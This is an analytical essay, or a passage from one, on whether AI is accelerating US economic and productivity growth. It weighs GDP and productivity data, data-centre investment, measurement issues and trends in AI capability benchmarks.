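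US GDP growth rose to an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A similar burst in 2025 soon faded. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth falling from 4% in the second quarter of that year to 0.2% in the fourth.

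TFP has grown more slowly than output per hour. It rose by 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), and has averaged 1.0% a year since 2019. So well over half of the growth in output per hour in 2025 came from extra equipment and a more skilled workforce. During the computer boom, TFP grew by 1.7% a year in Bergeaud's series, although his method differs from the Bureau's.

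Canada and China also show little sign of a speed-up. Canada's output per hour fell by 1% in the second quarter of 2025 and rose by 0.9% in the third, according to Global News' *Productivity and hourly wages see small bump amid economic worries*, leaving it slightly below its first-quarter level. However, the trade war with the United States makes Canada a poor test. China's total output grew by 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026, down from 5% in 2025.

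### Spending on data centres

According to early estimates in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in software at 9.6%. This spending adds less to GDP than to investment, because American companies import most of the equipment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $30 million.

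In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the total effect. He finds that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The stock market boom, which has made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. The economy was already near full employment, so part of the extra demand pushed up interest rates and held back other investment, such as housing.

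Furman's figures are for the level of GDP. Other estimates are for its growth rate:

- The consultancy Capital Economics, cited in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, estimates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026.
- Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the contribution in 2025 at 0.4 points.
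- PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports a share of about one third, which would be around 0.7 points if the economy grew by 2%.

CBS News also reports a Federal Reserve estimate that AI-related investment accounts for about 20% of GDP. That must mean 20% of GDP growth, or about 0.4 percentage points. The biggest data-centre builders will spend around $800 billion in 2026, less than 3% of US GDP.

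Much of the disagreement is probably about how to treat imports. If most of the equipment comes from abroad, an estimate that counts all the investment without subtracting imports will be several times too high.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. Capital Economics expects spending by the biggest builders to double in 2026, rising by about $400 billion, and then to rise by about $200 billion in 2027, to $1 trillion. If it then stayed at $1 trillion a year, it would add nothing further to growth, although companies would be building more data centres than ever. Unless the new data centres make the rest of the economy more productive, this part of the speed-up will end and growth will return to its old rate.

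It could also end with a temporary fall below that rate. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual drop in AI spending would take about 0.1 percentage points off growth. The loss would be larger if share prices fell too. Furman's model is roughly symmetric, so an end to both booms would undo the 0.6% gain, and would do so faster than the gain built up.

### The business cycle

Output per hour usually falls at the start of a recession and rises in the recovery, because firms adjust their workforces more slowly than their sales change. Something similar happened after the pandemic. In early estimates for the first quarter of 2022, output fell at an annual rate of 2.8% while hours worked rose at 3.7%. Output per hour fell by 1.5% over the year, according to FRED. Firms then increased output with few extra hours, and productivity recovered.

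The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Productivity grew by about 2.5% a year between 2022 and 2025, but by only 1.5% a year between 2021 and 2025, the same as the average for 2007–19. Starting in 2021 is a little misleading, because productivity was unusually high during the pandemic. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, before the pandemic.

Some of the improvement may also come from errors in counting workers. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) warns that estimates will be biased if official data leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. For example, if hours worked grew by 0.7% a year but statisticians recorded 0.2%, measured productivity growth would be half a percentage point too high.

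### Gains from using AI

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find only small effects of AI on productivity so far. They conclude that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. They report that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, although he calls the signs debatable. The job site Indeed's research group is more optimistic and sees an emerging structural shift, because output has kept growing for two years with almost no increase in hours worked (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). The business cycle or uncounted workers could also explain that pattern, so it is weak evidence about AI.

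The timing of recent productivity growth suggests that AI is not its main cause. Output per hour has grown by about 2.7% a year since the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. But growth was fastest in 2023 and early 2024, when few firms used generative AI, and it has slowed as more of them have adopted it. If AI were the main cause, growth should have risen as adoption spread. AI could still be adding a few tenths of a point to growth while the recovery from 2022 fades.

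Nordhaus counted a rising capital share of income among the signs that explosive growth is approaching. Workers' share of business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, but it had been drifting down for decades before generative AI existed.

### How long a change takes to detect

Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of s percentage points, and its average rises by d points. The standard error of an average over n years is s/√n, if the years are independent. For the rise to be twice as large as the standard error, the number of years must be at least

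n = (2s/d)²

If the standard deviation of annual growth, s, were 1.5 points, a one-point rise in growth would take nine years to stand out. Over the postwar decades, quarterly growth in the official series had a standard deviation of about 3.9 points at an annual rate. If quarters are independent, averaging four of them halves this to an s of 1.95 points, and a one-point rise would take about 15 years to stand out.

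| Rise in growth (points a year) | Years to detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 380 | Arnon's estimate of AI's peak effect |
| 0.7 | 31 | Growth since 2019 compared with 2007–19 |
| 1.0 | 15 | Growth in 1995–2000 compared with 1990–95 |
| 1.5 | 7 | The computer boom of 1995 to 2004 |
| 4.0 | 1 | Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation in 2030 |

The true waits are probably somewhat shorter, because a high quarter often follows a low one and the errors partly cancel out. Growth has also been less erratic recently, with a quarterly standard deviation of about 1.5 points since the start of 2024. At that level, a one-point rise would stand out after nine quarters. By this easier test, average growth of about 2.5% since the end of 2023 is just distinguishable from 1.5%. But those years included no recession, and the test can't identify the cause of a rise.

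Past turning points were also hard to recognise. Productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in 1947–73 to 1.2% in 1973–79, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By the formula, a fall of that size takes about six years to detect, so it would not have been clear until 1979. The computer boom would have become clear in 2002, two years before it ended.

Early signs can also mislead. In 1995 Andrew Filardo, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, examined claims that US productivity had begun to grow faster. Sceptics replied that such speed-ups had often been cyclical, and the usual measure had recently been biased upwards. Later official figures showed productivity growth of only 1.5% a year for 1990–95, so there had been little speed-up to detect. The real one was just beginning, and growth averaged 2.5% a year over the next five years.

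Revisions also make a speed-up harder to detect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first estimated productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, and now puts it at 1.2%. It raised its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.3% to 0.8% in the August edition of *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), and then to 1.4%. It will probably also raise its third-quarter estimate of 3.6% in the release due on 8 December, because it calculated that figure before GDP was revised upward.

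In March 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by 2.6% over the four quarters of 2023, and the figure is now 3.5%. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) find that revisions like this typically come several years after the first release and have made the current trend harder to judge.

### Faster progress in AI itself

AI systems have improved faster since 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many AI tests into a single scale. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. It has risen by 14 points a year since. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and estimated rates of 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

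The latest models are ahead of even the faster trend. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, when the trend implied 168. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. The score is at the top of the 90% range that Epoch AI's method gives for a new record-holder, so it may be a sign of further acceleration but could easily be chance.

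METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, has also started growing faster. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that this growth became 40% faster in October 2024. For example, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every five.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The measures were the capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests and a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Two straight lines best described the first three, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Results on the machine-learning problems showed no acceleration.

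Progress may have settled at a higher rate, as a pair of straight lines would imply, or it may still be accelerating, since several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well. The scale of the index is also somewhat arbitrary, so a steady 14 points a year doesn't correspond to any particular percentage growth in what AI can do, let alone in what it adds to the economy.

OpenAI has published more direct evidence about AI's contribution to research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

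At these success rates, the tasks agents fail at could still limit the speed-up considerably. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The actual effect could be smaller, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. It could also be larger if agents do useful work that nobody would otherwise have time for.

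### Whether the faster pace will last

The case for a temporary burst starts with two changes in 2024. Developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models use more computing power for each answer. Both could produce rapid gains at first because developers started from a low base.

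Suppose a company spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning, and that spending grows 20-fold a year while the whole budget grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share of the budget rises fivefold each year, from 1% to 5% to 25%, and reaches 100% in just under three years. After that, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget. If gains depend on how quickly reinforcement learning expands, progress will slow even though the company is spending more than ever.

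Spending on computing can't keep growing fourfold a year for long either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $2.5 trillion, more than twice what Capital Economics expects all the biggest data-centre builders to spend in 2027.

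Epoch AI points out that the measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Developers may run out of such tasks, and progress elsewhere may never have accelerated as much. The machine-learning problems that showed no change fit this explanation, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare them with.

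On the other hand, the faster trend has lasted for more than two years, and it continued after an apparent slowdown. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on the capabilities index. No model had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line stood at 164.5. By November the record had reached 174, although someone looking only at the figures to mid-August might have concluded that the gains from reinforcement learning were running out.

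Developers may also find new sources of progress before the old ones are exhausted, as computer makers did when they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors. AI agents could help, and their success rate on OpenAI's research tasks doubled in seven months. This feedback might lead through Ord's phases of acceleration, but the figures measure help with individual tasks and are not yet evidence of faster discovery overall.

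The one-off explanation convincingly accounts for why progress sped up in 2024, but it has so far been a poor guide to when progress would slow. A slowdown in spending is easier to predict. At current growth rates, spending will probably slow within about three years, and better software would then have to make up for it.

### Growth forecasts and what they leave out

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary much more than the recent data do, from Arnon's boost of at most 0.2 percentage points a year to McCluskey's total growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. If US productivity growth reached 6% in 2030, as in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, official figures would show it within about a year. Economists could not distinguish Arnon's forecast from no effect even with a lifetime of such figures, so they would have to look for the gains in particular firms and industries.

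Many forecasts are also unclear about what would follow a peak. Arnon does say that growth returns almost to its old rate. Morningstar projects that the investment boom will slow in 2027, and Capital Economics thinks a drag on growth is possible in 2028. But a forecast that growth will pass 30% in some year could be correct whatever happened afterwards, and Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately define explosive growth to include a short surge.

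Questions about average growth have the opposite problem, because an average can hide a boom. If income per person grew by 20% a year for the next decade and then by 2% a year until 2100, average growth would be only a little over 4% a year. In the survey that Davidson cites, all the economists thought average growth would very probably stay below 5%, but an economist who expected this boom could have given the same answer.
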